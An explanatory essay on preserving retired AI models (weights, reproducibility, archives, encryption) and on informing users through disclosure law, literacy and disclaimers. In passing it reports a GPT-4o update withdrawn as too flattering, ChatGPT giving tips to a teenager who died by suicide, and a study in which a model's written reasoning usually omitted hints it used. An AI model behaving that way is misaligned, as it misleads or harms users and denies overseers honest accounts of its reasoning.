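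Harm to users is a common reason for taking systems out of service. Of the 30 changes that Do and colleagues collected, 15 were at least partly a response to safety concerns, regulation or other outside rules. Character.AI, for instance, ended open-ended chat for users under 18 after intense legal pressure that followed a 14-year-old user's suicide. OpenAI withdrew an April 2025 update to GPT-4o within days because it made the model too flattering. An unlimited right to autosave would have obliged both companies to keep offering something they had come to think dangerous.

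A harmful system can be withdrawn without being destroyed, and the harm may be a reason to keep a copy. A family suing over a child's death may need experts to test the version of the model the child used, and a builder facing such a lawsuit has an obvious motive to delete it. Researchers who want to know why an update made a model so flattering need a copy of the updated model. Destruction is easier to justify when the stored copy is itself dangerous, for example because a thief could use it to attack people.

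### Sealed and delayed access

Archives have long kept records that nobody may yet read. The US government keeps each person's census answers confidential for 72 years so that historians can eventually study them without exposing the people who filled in the forms. A builder could likewise store a retired model without offering it to the public, and let courts, regulators and approved researchers test it under supervision. Anthropic already keeps its stored model weights closed to the public, but it alone decides who may access them.

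Sealing meets the duty to future historians and allows later study of a harmful model. It can also be compatible with the purpose of some deletion orders. If an order is meant to stop a company profiting from data it should not have had, an independent archive could hold a copy out of the company's reach without defeating that purpose. If the order is meant to protect the people in the data, deletion is safer because any copy could leak. The GDPR partly accommodates this distinction by letting public-interest archives refuse erasure requests that would seriously impair their work. A company's private store would probably not qualify. A builder must obey a deletion order, but regulators could consider whether an archive should receive a sealed copy before they issue one.

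A sealed copy may do little good for users in mourning, or even some harm. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of online communities, found that people who believed a change was reversible could get stuck repeatedly trying to fix their companions, while those who had chosen the ending showed more closure. Anthropic's hope of bringing models back "at some point" could keep some people waiting for years. A builder who seals a model should therefore tell its users whether they can expect it back and, if so, when.

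## What must be saved so that an AI system can be run again later?

A court that unseals a retired chatbot in twenty years and wants to question it will need the model's weights as well as the software and settings that affected its answers. Nobody can replace lost weights, because training again, even on the same data, would almost certainly produce a somewhat different model. The builder may store the software and settings elsewhere and change them more often than the weights.

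| Part | What it does | What happens without the original |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hold what the model learned in training | Nobody can restore the model |
| Model code | Sets out the calculations that use the weights | The weights are an unlabelled list of numbers |
| Tokenizer | Cuts text into units, called tokens, and numbers them | The model receives the wrong words |
| Sampling settings | Control how the program picks each token from the model's probabilities | Answers become more repetitive or more erratic |
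| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions, usually hidden from users | The model's character and rules change |
| Tools | Let the model search the web or run programs | Some tasks fail |
| User memory | Stores facts from a user's earlier conversations | A companion treats its user as a stranger |
| Supporting software | Supplies standard functions that the model code relies on | The code does not start, or behaves differently |
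| Hardware | Does the arithmetic | The software needs an emulator or a rewrite |

Many products also run separate filters on what users type and what the model replies. A system restored without them could be more harmful than the one people used.

Several of these parts take up little space, so they are easy to keep and easy to forget. Mistakes with them can also be hard to notice. Suppose a model learned that token 512 is "loan", and a later tokenizer uses 512 for "lawn". Someone who asks the restored model about a lawn will get an answer about loans, with no error message.

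Particle physicists have already had trouble rerunning saved models, which they publish as part of their results and other physicists need to run years later. Buckley, Corpe and colleagues (2025) report in *Enabling stable preservation of ML algorithms in high-energy physics with petrifyML* that one common way of saving a model from Python depends so heavily on software versions that, unless the matching software is kept too, it "cannot be considered model preservation". ONNX, a format designed to move models between programs, is more stable, but for a time the latest ONNX software produced files by default that the latest version of the usual program for running them could not load. In another case, the saved file contained no record of a model's last input because the model never used it.

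Buckley and colleagues' software can translate a small model into plain C++ or Python code that needs no other software, but this isn't practical for large models. A model from one search for new particles contains 125,000 decision trees and would fill more than 30 million lines of code. The alternative is a container, which packages the model with all its supporting software. Containers are cumbersome and still need a machine that can run them, but they are a more realistic choice for a language model.

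Buckley and colleagues also warn that weights alone are not enough, and want physicists to publish documentation and validation data with them. Validation data can be as simple as a set of inputs and the original system's answers, which the builder has to record while that system still runs. Every few years, someone from outside the original team should try to start the stored copy and compare its answers with the record. *A Use Case Lens on Digital Cultural Heritage* (2025) describes work to date on preserving AI as modest, so few archives are likely to have much practice at this.

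### Why the same weights can give different answers

Comparing a restored model's answers with its earlier ones is hard because a model can give different answers on different hardware, even when every saved file is identical. This happens because computers round numbers as they add, so the order of addition can change the total. For example, a computer that keeps only three significant figures and adds 0.004 to 1.00 twice will get 1.00 both times. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and adding 1.00 gives 1.01. Language models add up long lists of numbers, and different chips split these sums in different ways.

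Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured the effect on four open models with seven or eight billion weights. They made the models always choose the most probable token, which removes deliberate randomness, and ran them on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size (the number of requests a machine processes together). When numbers were stored in a common two-byte format, one model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across the 12 set-ups, and its answers varied in length by about 9,000 tokens. With four-byte numbers, both differences disappeared.

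In one example, two runs produced the same text until the model chose between "know" and "have". In the first run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the second, "have" was slightly more likely, at 46.65% to 46.64%. The rest of each answer then built on different text. The effect was largest in models that write out long chains of reasoning, which give small differences more chances to change the output.

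Outputs can vary on a single machine too. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which found that online models' outputs vary mainly because the load on the server varies. A busy server processes bigger batches, which can change the order in which it adds numbers. The original service may therefore have given two people different answers to the same question because one asked at a busier time.

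Engineers can prevent much of this. Yuan and colleagues store the weights in two bytes but calculate in four, so an archive does not need twice the storage. Thinking Machines Lab wrote routines that give the same result whatever the batch size, although they make the main calculations about 20% slower. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents a method that produces identical results on different types of chip. These methods make future runs agree with one another, but they cannot reproduce an answer that a busy server gave years earlier unless someone recorded exactly how that server did its calculations.

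For most purposes, a restored model only needs to match the original's average behavior, but checking this takes many runs. If the original gave a dangerous answer to some question 1% of the time, an expert witness who asks a faithful copy once and gets a harmless answer has shown almost nothing. Even in 100 runs, the copy would have a 37% chance of never giving the dangerous answer (0.99¹⁰⁰). With 500 runs, that chance falls to about 0.7%.

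### Rebuilding ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, usually considered the first chatbot, at MIT in the early 1960s. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitates a psychotherapist by turning people's statements back into questions. Most people who have tried ELIZA have used an imitation. One, written by the programmer Bernie Cosell in the language Lisp, spread through universities over the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. A magazine printed another for home computers in 1977. The original was on a computer that never joined the ARPANET. For about fifty years, people wrongly believed that Weizenbaum had written the original in Lisp.

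In 2021 Jeff Shrager, who wrote the version of ELIZA for home computers, and the MIT archivist Myles Crowley found a printout of the original ELIZA in a box of Weizenbaum's papers. *ELIZA Reanimated* (Lane, Hay et al., 2025) describes how a team got it running. The papers contained a nearly complete program, early versions of DOCTOR and many of the supporting functions, about 2,600 lines in total, mostly without comments. Scanning software read the old print badly, so the team typed in most of the code by hand.

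ELIZA ran on an IBM 7094 under CTSS, an early system that let several people use one computer at once. Enthusiasts had already written a 7094 emulator and had CTSS working on it by the early 2000s. The project would have been far harder without their work.

Several functions were still missing. One appeared in a related version of Weizenbaum's software, so the team could work out its purpose and write a replacement. Another, LETTER, appeared in no manual or archive. The team inferred from how the rest of the program used it that it sorted characters into 14 categories, and wrote a new one. The emulated system also lacked the component that loads very large programs, but the component's source code had survived on copies of the system's tapes. ELIZA then started, but crashed after the user's first remark because of a single wrong character.

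The restored ELIZA held its first full conversations in December 2024. No sample conversation had survived for the scripts on the printout, so the team tested the program with the script from Weizenbaum's 1966 paper and compared the results with the conversation printed there. The program followed that conversation except in two places, where it lacked features that the paper describes. The printout was therefore a working ELIZA, but a different version from the published one.

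Running the program also revealed that ELIZA crashes when a remark contains a number, such as "you are 999 today". The team thinks this bug would have been very hard to find by reading the code. They left it in because a restored program should stay as close as possible to what its author wrote. By their count, 96% of the running code is exactly what they found, and they documented the rest. Keeping the bug seems right for the archive's copy, and anyone who wants ELIZA to handle numbers can fix a separate copy.

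The same approach has worked on an even older system, the Logic Theorist, a 1956 program that proved theorems in logic. *Executable Archaeology* (2026) describes running its original code by emulating the abstract machine it was written for. Running the original shows that the published code did what its authors reported, while rewriting the program's method in a modern language, which students can do as an introductory exercise, shows only that the method works.

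A language model would be easier to rebuild than ELIZA in one respect, because its arithmetic is mostly multiplication and addition. Any future computer with enough memory could do it from an exact description, without an emulator. But missing parts would be harder to replace. The team that rebuilt ELIZA could infer a missing function from the code around it, whereas missing weights could not be inferred from those that remained.

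### Releasing AlexNet

AlexNet's code, unlike ELIZA's, was never lost. AlexNet is the image-recognition network that persuaded most AI researchers to adopt neural networks in 2012. Alex Krizhevsky, a student at the University of Toronto, trained it at his parents' house on a computer with two graphics cards. He worked with his fellow student Ilya Sutskever and their supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton.

Hansen Hsu, a curator at the Computer History Museum in California, asked Krizhevsky in 2020 whether the museum could publish the code. Google owned it by then, having bought the three researchers' company. Hsu (2025), in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, reports that the negotiations took five years. The Google team also had to help the museum work out which code to release, because there had been many versions of AlexNet and several public collections of code under that name are other people's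 recreations based on the AlexNet paper. The museum published the 2012 version in March 2025.

The difficulties this time were getting permission and identifying the version, though nobody had to reconstruct missing functions. A builder could avoid both difficulties by settling the licence and labelling the version when a system is retired.

To recognise pictures as AlexNet did in 2012, someone needs its trained weights as well as its source code, or has to train it again on ImageNet, the collection of photographs it learned from. The old code may also need changes. According to Krizhevsky's page at the University of Toronto, parts of some earlier code he wrote for graphics cards may not work on newer ones. These problems are manageable for AlexNet because the original training needed only a home computer, but no museum has the resources to repeat the training of a current model.

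### Running a system and studying it

Researchers often need information that they cannot get by running a working copy of a system. They can find out that a lender's model refuses a certain applicant, but not how many such people applied, what the staff did with the score or why the builder chose those inputs. For that they need test results, records of design decisions and logs of actual use. They also need the training data. The model can run without them, but they may be the only way to find out why it learned something.

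The Open Source AI Definition calls for builders to describe their training data well enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system (quoted in a talk by Di Cosmo, 2025). This is useful for study, but a substantially equivalent system would not satisfy a user who wants GPT-4o back, or a court that needs the version a child used.

Records are also a fallback if the working copy fails. Anthropic has promised to write a report on each model it retires and to keep that report with the model's weights. The report will probably still be readable long after the software needed to run the model has stopped working, though Anthropic decides what it includes.

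### What storage costs

The two terabytes of a trillion-weight model are cheap to store. Prices vary between suppliers and over time, but at an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, one copy costs $480 a year and three copies cost $1,440.

To answer questions quickly, the model must be held in the memory of specialised chips. If each chip holds 80 gigabytes, the weights alone fill 25 of them. At $2 an hour per chip, keeping the model available all year costs $438,000, about 900 times as much as storing one copy. The gap would still be very large even if the assumptions were wrong by a factor of ten.

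This cost also grows with every model a company retires. Häggström's *On model weight preservation* quotes Anthropic's explanation that the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available rise roughly in line with the number of models. A stored model could instead be run only when someone needs it. At the same assumed prices, a court or a research group could run it for a week for $8,400. An archive could offer such runs on request, much as libraries bring rare books to a reading room.

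An archive should keep a model's weights in their original form. Rounding each two-byte weight to one byte would halve the storage bill, but that bill is already small, and the rounding would change some of the model's answers.

### How copies get lost

Suppose an archive keeps three copies, and each has a 1% chance of being lost in a given year. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all three in the same year is 0.01³, or one in a million. This assumes that someone notices each loss and replaces the copy within the year. If nobody checks, each copy has a 39% chance of being lost within 50 years, and the chance of losing all three is about 6%.

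The owner is a bigger risk than the disks. If one company holds all three copies and has a 2% chance each year of closing and deleting them, the chance of losing everything within 50 years is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. More copies in the same hands would not help. Copies with different owners would:

| Arrangement | Chance of losing every copy within 50 years |
|---|---|
| One owner holds all the copies | 64% |
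| Three owners hold one copy each, and nobody replaces an owner that closes | 26% |
| Three owners hold one copy each, and a new owner replaces any that closes within the year | 0.04% |

The table includes only the risk that owners close, at 2% a year each, and treats the closures as independent. That is optimistic, just as it was optimistic to expect separately written programs to make independent mistakes. A single law could require all three owners to delete their copies, or they might all depend on the same grant. If there is a 0.1% chance each year of an event that destroys every copy, the risk over 50 years rises from 0.04% to about 5%. Having owners in different countries with different sources of money therefore reduces the risk more than making additional copies.

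Anthropic has promised to keep its weights for at least as long as the company exists, which corresponds to the first row, but nobody knows whether 2% is the right figure for Anthropic.

### Who keeps models today

Software Heritage, a French-based archive of source code, is the best example of keeping copies with different owners. Another organisation runs a mirror of the archive in Greece, and a German university is preparing one. The archive is also adding a mirror in Spain and now holds more than 27 billion different files, according to Software Heritage's *Beyond Stargate*. Di Cosmo puts its size at about two petabytes. A thousand models with a trillion weights each would take up as much space, so an archive that accepted every version of every large model would soon become larger than Software Heritage.

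Museums can preserve a few famous systems. In *CHM Makes AlexNet Source Code Available to the Public* (2025), the Computer History Museum commits to preserving AlexNet's source code for the long term. The museum has also published the source code of programs such as MacPaint and Photoshop.

An archive for AI itself is only just starting. The Internet Archive (2026) announced an independent Swiss foundation in St. Gallen that will collect generative AI. According to heise online's *Humanity's Memory*, the foundation is working with the University of St. Gallen to set up an archive under Professor Damian Borth that aims to keep both the models and their output.

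Many builders publish their weights on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. This makes the models easy to copy, but the site is no substitute for an archive, which should keep items accessible even if depositors rename or delete their pages. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) found that 95 of 52,227 model pages became inaccessible during the study. That is only 0.2%, and some owners may just have renamed their pages.

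None of these institutions can save weights that a builder keeps private. vale.rocks' *AI model history is being lost* gives the example of the model that ChatGPT launched with in 2022, which the public can no longer use. It is probably one of the most historically important programs of the century so far, and its survival depends on OpenAI.

### Protecting stored weights from theft

Builders have good reason to hesitate before handing over such weights, because extra copies protect against loss but give thieves more places to try. If each copy has a 1% chance of being stolen in a given year, three copies have about a 3% chance that a thief gets at least one. Over 50 years, the chance is 78%, compared with 39% for a single copy. This doesn't matter if the model's weights are already public, but if the model could help someone attack computer networks, a single theft could be worse than losing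 it.

Encryption eases the conflict, because a stolen copy is useless without the key. But if one person holds the only key, losing it makes all three copies unreadable. Secret sharing, a technique the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, avoids this. If the key is the number 7, for example, the archive can draw a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and give each of three custodians one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two custodians can draw the line through their points and read off the 7. A single point isn't enough, because lines through it can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use very large numbers and a different kind of arithmetic, so that a single point reveals nothing about the key. The archive can still open the model if it loses one custodian, and a thief needs points from two custodians to decrypt a stolen copy.

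However, the encryption may not stay secure for as long as the archive keeps the files. If cryptographers break the method in thirty years, the archive can re-encrypt its own copies with a better one, but not a copy that someone has already stolen. The archive therefore still has to protect the encrypted files from theft.

An archive can restrict outgoing data more easily than a company that runs the model, because an archive seldom needs to send much out. It could keep most copies on disks with no network connection and limit the connection speed of the rest. At 10 megabits a second, sending out two terabytes would take more than 18 days, which gives staff time to notice. Someone with permission to remove the model could collect a disk in person.

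Most people who need the model would not have to remove it from the archive. Researchers and expert witnesses could send questions to a copy running there and take away only the answers. To let them check that they are testing the right model, the builder can publish a fingerprint of its files on the day it is retired. This is a short number computed from the files' contents, and it changes if anyone alters even one weight. Software Heritage's identifiers for source code, now an international standard (ISO/IEC 18670), are designed to allow this kind of check. The fingerprint does not reveal the weights, and a company facing a lawsuit could not substitute a safer version without detection.

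## What should builders teach users, and does it work?

People who use an AI system need simpler knowledge than experts, who can study the system by testing a stored copy. Users should know that it is a machine, what it can and cannot do, how it tends to fail, and that its displays of feeling result from its design or training. For example, a customer using a bank's chatbot should know that no human is reading the chat, that the chatbot can explain a fee but not waive it, that it sometimes invents account rules, and that its apologies are not evidence of regret.

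Bryson once programmed a robot to remember where it had been and its past battery level. When the level fell by half a volt, the robot said so aloud. She knew exactly why it spoke, so she felt no obligation towards it, but a visitor might have taken the remark for a complaint. Builders of large models have a harder job, because they cannot trace a chatbot's expression of sadness to a line of code. They can still tell users that such expressions come from training and are poor evidence of suffering.

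Users' feelings are a bad guide to whether a robot deserves ethical attention. When people asked whether it was wrong to unplug Cog, the MIT robot, the project's leaders at first answered that a robot deserves ethical attention once people empathise with it. Their later policy was to stop unplugging Cog when their graduate students felt bad about it. Bryson objected that people empathise with soap opera characters and pet rocks, yet fail to empathise with other humans because of differences as minor as religion.

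### Why warnings come last

ISO 12100, the basic international standard for machinery safety, ranks ways to reduce risk in the same order as IEC 61508, with information for users after safe design and guards. A manufacturer that could enclose a saw blade is therefore not allowed to leave it exposed and print a warning on the case instead.

Guards rank above warnings because a guard protects even people who have never heard of the hazard, whereas a warning works only if the user notices it, reads it, understands it, remembers it at the right moment and acts on it. If 80% of users manage each step, only about a third manage all five (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Even at 90% per step, about four in ten users remain unprotected. The percentages are invented, but losses at each step compound in any sequence like this.

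The same order makes sense for AI. Nobody has found a way to stop language models from ever making false statements, so their builders have to warn users that this can happen. But the builder of a coding agent can keep it away from live databases, so warning users that it might delete one does not excuse giving it access. A builder who relies on a warning should be able to explain why neither a safer design nor a guard would have worked.

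### What the law makes builders tell people

The EU's AI Act includes a duty to educate, but it mainly benefits staff. Article 4 originally required builders and operators to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and others who run AI systems for them. The Digital Omnibus, the amendment of July 2026, weakened this duty. Companies must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but need not guarantee any specific level in any individual. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) prints both the old and new wording. The European Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply.

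The change is defensible because no employer can guarantee what an employee will learn, although the old wording required only a company's best efforts towards a stated result. Under the new wording, a company could arguably comply by running a course from which nobody learns much. Neither version requires companies to teach their customers, although the Act's definition of AI literacy includes the people AI systems affect.

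Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026, does protect the public. Builders must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) limit this exception to cases where there is almost no doubt. It covers a coding assistant available only to professional developers, but not a robot pet that looks and behaves much like a real animal.

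The guidelines are not binding, but they specify what counts as telling people they are dealing with an AI. A statement in the terms and conditions is not enough, nor is calling the system an "assistant" or mentioning that it "uses LLMs". One prominent notice before the first interaction is usually enough. The European Commission thinks reminders are probably needed in riskier cases, such as companion chatbots, systems that talk to children, and advice on health or money. It also wants builders to avoid "banner blindness", where people see a notice so often that they stop noticing it. AI agents should disclose that they are AI and whom they are acting for, so that someone who receives an agent's email can tell who is responsible for it.

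Article 50 also requires builders to mark generated images, sound, video and text in a way that machines can detect. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply with this requirement (Faegre Drinker, 2026). People learn from the notices and marks that AI is involved, but they also need to know how reliable it is. A customer who has read "you are interacting with an AI system" still doesn't know whether its answers about mortgages are right 99% of the time or 70%.

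California regulates companion chatbots more closely. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, but not customer service bots or most voice-controlled speakers. If a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human, the company must say clearly that it is not one. The company must also have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including referring users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. It must tell users it knows to be minors that they are talking to AI and, under the law as passed in 2025, remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human.

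According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, California's law was the first of its kind with protections tailored to minors. New York's earlier law requires reminders every three hours for adults too. Both rules could miss heavy users. A 15-year-old who talks to a companion chatbot for two hours every evening spends 14 hours a week with it, but may never reach three hours in one sitting. California's rule also does nothing for a child who has convinced the company they are an adult.

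The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1119* (2026), which amends the section containing these notices, added stronger measures in September 2026. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that the law imposes time limits for minors and requires chatbots to have safety plans and built-in mental health resources. If a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, the company must alert the parents. The law, which OpenAI supported, is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after ChatGPT had given him tips. California has thus moved from information to guards, which engineers rank higher, because a time limit works even on a teenager who ignores every notice.

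### Showing people how a machine decides

Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017) tested a more ambitious form of disclosure in *Improving robot transparency*. They used a small wheeled robot that moved around a room looking for people. The robot chose its actions from a hierarchy of plans, and a live display showed which plans were active. In an online experiment, 45 people watched a video of the robot, about half of them with the display beside it, and then explained what the robot was doing and why. The researchers scored the explanations for accuracy from 0 to 6. The average was about 1.9 without the display and 3.4 with it. People who watched the robot in person also understood it much better with the display.

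To the researchers' surprise, about 65% of those who saw the display in the online experiment said the robot was thinking, compared with 36% of those who did not. They did not rate it as more intelligent, however. The display may have given people something to call thinking, whereas without it they saw only a machine bumping about. Bryson hoped that knowledge would reduce over-identification, but people who saw the display understood the robot better and were also more inclined to describe it in human terms.

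The method requires a program whose decisions form a hierarchy that fits on a chart, and a large language model has no such hierarchy. Many chatbots show a written chain of reasoning, which looks similar but is less trustworthy. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested this by adding hints to questions and checking whether models that used a hint mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so about 25% of the time. Later models may disclose more, but a builder who offers such text as an explanation should first check how often it leaves out something that affected the answer.

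### Does AI literacy make people more careful?

Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found that people who understand AI less tend to be more willing to use it, contrary to what most people expect. Their paper, *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, combines data from many countries with six further studies. Among one group of American students, those who knew less about AI were more likely to use it for their assignments. People with low AI literacy were more inclined to see AI as magical and to feel awe when it did something that seemed to require human qualities, such as offering emotional support, although they did not consider it more capable or more ethical than other people did. The link between low literacy and willingness to use AI weakened or reversed for tasks that do not seem distinctively human.

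This suggests that teaching people how AI works might make them more cautious about relying on it for comfort or advice. It also gives builders a commercial reason not to teach them. Tully, Longoni and Appel point out that explaining AI could make it less appealing, and that companies might gain by targeting people who know little about it. Because teaching users could lose builders customers, someone probably needs to enforce the duty to do it.

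These findings come from comparing people who already differ in what they know, and who also differ in other ways. Experiments in which people are taught about AI have had less encouraging results. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly assigned some final-year school students to read a text about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it properly. All the students then solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT's suggestions, half of which were wrong. Overall, the students adopted 52.1% of the wrong suggestions. Those who had read the text did not reject significantly more of them, but they ignored more of the correct ones.

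The text had therefore made the students more suspicious without making them better at telling good advice from bad. Suppose a student receives ten suggestions, eight of them right. If the text leads the student to reject one more at random, that suggestion will be right four times out of five. Teaching helps only if people learn when to be suspicious, which may require practice on examples with known answers rather than a page of general advice.

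Longer training does not fully protect people from wrong AI advice either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) describes a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Half the doctors received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases, and their average score was 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those whose advice contained no deliberate errors. Because all the doctors had been trained, the trial could not measure how much worse they would have done without the training.

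Knowing about AI may even make people overconfident. In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) had 246 people solve 20 problems from the American law school admission test with an AI's help. They scored about three points higher than people who had taken the test without AI, but overestimated their own scores by about four points. Those who knew more about AI judged their performance less accurately. This is only a correlation. Literacy tests also usually measure technical knowledge, which matters less to most users than knowing whether a particular answer is right.

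### The disappearance of medical disclaimers

Unlike a course, a disclaimer reaches people when they need it. *A systematic analysis of declining medical safety messaging in generative AI models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) measured how often AI systems include one when they answer medical questions. The researchers used 500 questions and 1,500 images (mammograms, chest X-rays and pictures of skin) and searched the answers for phrases such as a statement that the system is not a doctor. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025 for written questions, and from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025 for images.

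The study counted only disclaimers within the answers, so it would have excluded a permanent line under the chat window saying that the system makes mistakes. The models also became more accurate over the same period, which might justify fewer warnings but is a poor reason to drop them almost completely. As a system improves, people have more reason to trust it and fewer chances to learn from its mistakes, so they may be less prepared for the serious errors that remain.

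Restoring a disclaimer to every answer would not help much, because people still couldn't tell which answers to check. Suppose 50 of 1,000 medical answers are wrong. If all 1,000 carry the same warning, a reader has to check every one to find the 50 errors. If only the 100 answers that the system rates least certain carry a warning, and 30 of those are wrong, the reader can find 30 errors by checking 100 answers. The other 20 errors are among the 900 answers without a warning.

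Experimental evidence supports warnings that express real doubt. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the system's answers began with a first-person expression of uncertainty, people agreed with it less often and got more questions right, apparently because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers, though they still accepted some. A similar warning in impersonal language had a weaker, statistically insignificant effect.

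"I'm not sure" tells users that an answer may be wrong, but it also makes the system sound more like a person, and users need to know that it isn't one. Banning the word "I" from medical answers on principle would be wrong if the word prevents mistakes, although a companion for children might call for a different choice. Selective warnings can also increase belief in false claims that have no warning. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook et al., 2020) reports this effect in experiments that attached warnings to some false news headlines but not others. A builder who flags doubtful answers should therefore measure how much users believe the answers without flags.

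### Do reminders help lonely users?

Reminders that a chatbot is not human are based on the assumption that people forget this, or that they would behave differently if they kept it in mind. Some evidence supports the second assumption. In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) found that AI-written messages made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but that people felt less heard once they learned a message came from AI. In nine studies with 6,282 participants, Rubin and colleagues (2025) similarly found that people rated the same AI-written replies to their emotional situations as more empathic and supportive when they believed a human had sent them.

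A reminder may therefore take away some of the comfort a chatbot gives. That could help someone who is neglecting friends for it, but harm someone who has nobody else to talk to late at night. The public health researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue in *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky* (2026) that people who seek out companion chatbots usually know what they are, so repeating it may do little to prevent attachment and could add to the distress of isolated users. Theirs is an opinion article, and the experiments on labels mostly involved brief exchanges with strangers. Those experiments measured the effect of a label on a single message, so they cannot show how a reminder every three hours affects someone who has talked to the same companion for a year.

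Knowing that a machine wrote something does not always protect people from its influence either. In an experiment by Gallegos and colleagues (2025), 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about public policies. Some were told that an AI had written them, some were told that a human expert had, and some were told nothing. The arguments moved opinions by an average of 9.74 percentage points, and the labels made no significant difference, although nearly 95% of those who saw a label believed it.

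The first notice is still worth giving because people are entitled to know whether they are confiding in a person, whatever effect the knowledge has on them. The case for repeating it is weaker and should depend on trials. These should randomly assign lonely users to different kinds of reminder and follow them for months, measuring their distress and how much time they spend with other people. Until someone runs such trials, a reminder that suggests an activity, such as taking a break or calling a friend, seems more likely to help than one that only repeats what the user already knows.

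### The name "Autopilot"

A builder's marketing can undermine its instructions. Tesla's manuals told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over at any time, but the company called the system Autopilot. In a 2019 survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, about 2,000 drivers were given the names of five driver-assistance systems without the names of their makers. Of those asked about "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using it. No more than 33% thought so for any other name. The survey measured what people inferred from a name, and owners presumably learn more from driving the car, but the name reaches everyone, including the many people who never read the whole manual.

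The most important court case about Autopilot concerns a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. George McGee was using the system in his Tesla Model S when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

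In August 2025 a jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a crash involving Autopilot. It ordered the company to pay $200 million in punitive damages and about $43 million in compensation, which implies that it valued the whole loss at about $130 million. The plaintiffs had argued that the design was defective and that Tesla had failed to warn drivers properly. Their lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, told the jury that Tesla's choice of the name Autopilot showed it was willing to mislead people, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash*.

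Tesla has serious arguments. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control, and he was looking for his phone instead of watching the road. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) stresses that the jury itself held the driver primarily responsible, and contends that nothing Tesla did deserved punishment. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed, and the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeal court to cancel the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would be about $129 million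 if the court counted only Tesla's share of the compensation.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. The Chamber, which represents American businesses, objects to a legal duty to fit safety features that are not standard in the industry. Tesla's manual described Autopilot's steering function as meant for roads such as motorways, but the car let drivers switch it on elsewhere. After an earlier fatal crash, the US National Transportation Safety Board had recommended in 2017 that manufacturers prevent drivers from using such systems outside the conditions they were designed for. A car that can detect what road it is on could enforce that limit. ISO 12100 ranks warnings below design, so by its logic Tesla should have used that safeguard before relying on the manual, whatever other manufacturers did.

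The jury also heard about the design, so it is impossible to say how much the name contributed to the verdict. According to the trade site Electrek, the case matters more because a jury saw Tesla's internal evidence and weighed how the company had marketed the system than because of its size. A California ruling dealt only with the marketing. In December 2025 the state's DMV adopted an administrative judge's finding that the name Autopilot was misleading and broke state law. The judge had recommended a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars, but the DMV gave the company time to correct its marketing first. Tesla stopped using the name in California and avoided the suspension in February 2026. That month it also went to court to have the finding set aside.

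By then the name had been in use for more than ten years. Changing it cost Tesla little compared with redesigning a car and required nothing from drivers. A product's name, advertisements and voice are therefore better treated as part of its design than its instructions. If they give users a false belief, the builder should change them before adding a warning.

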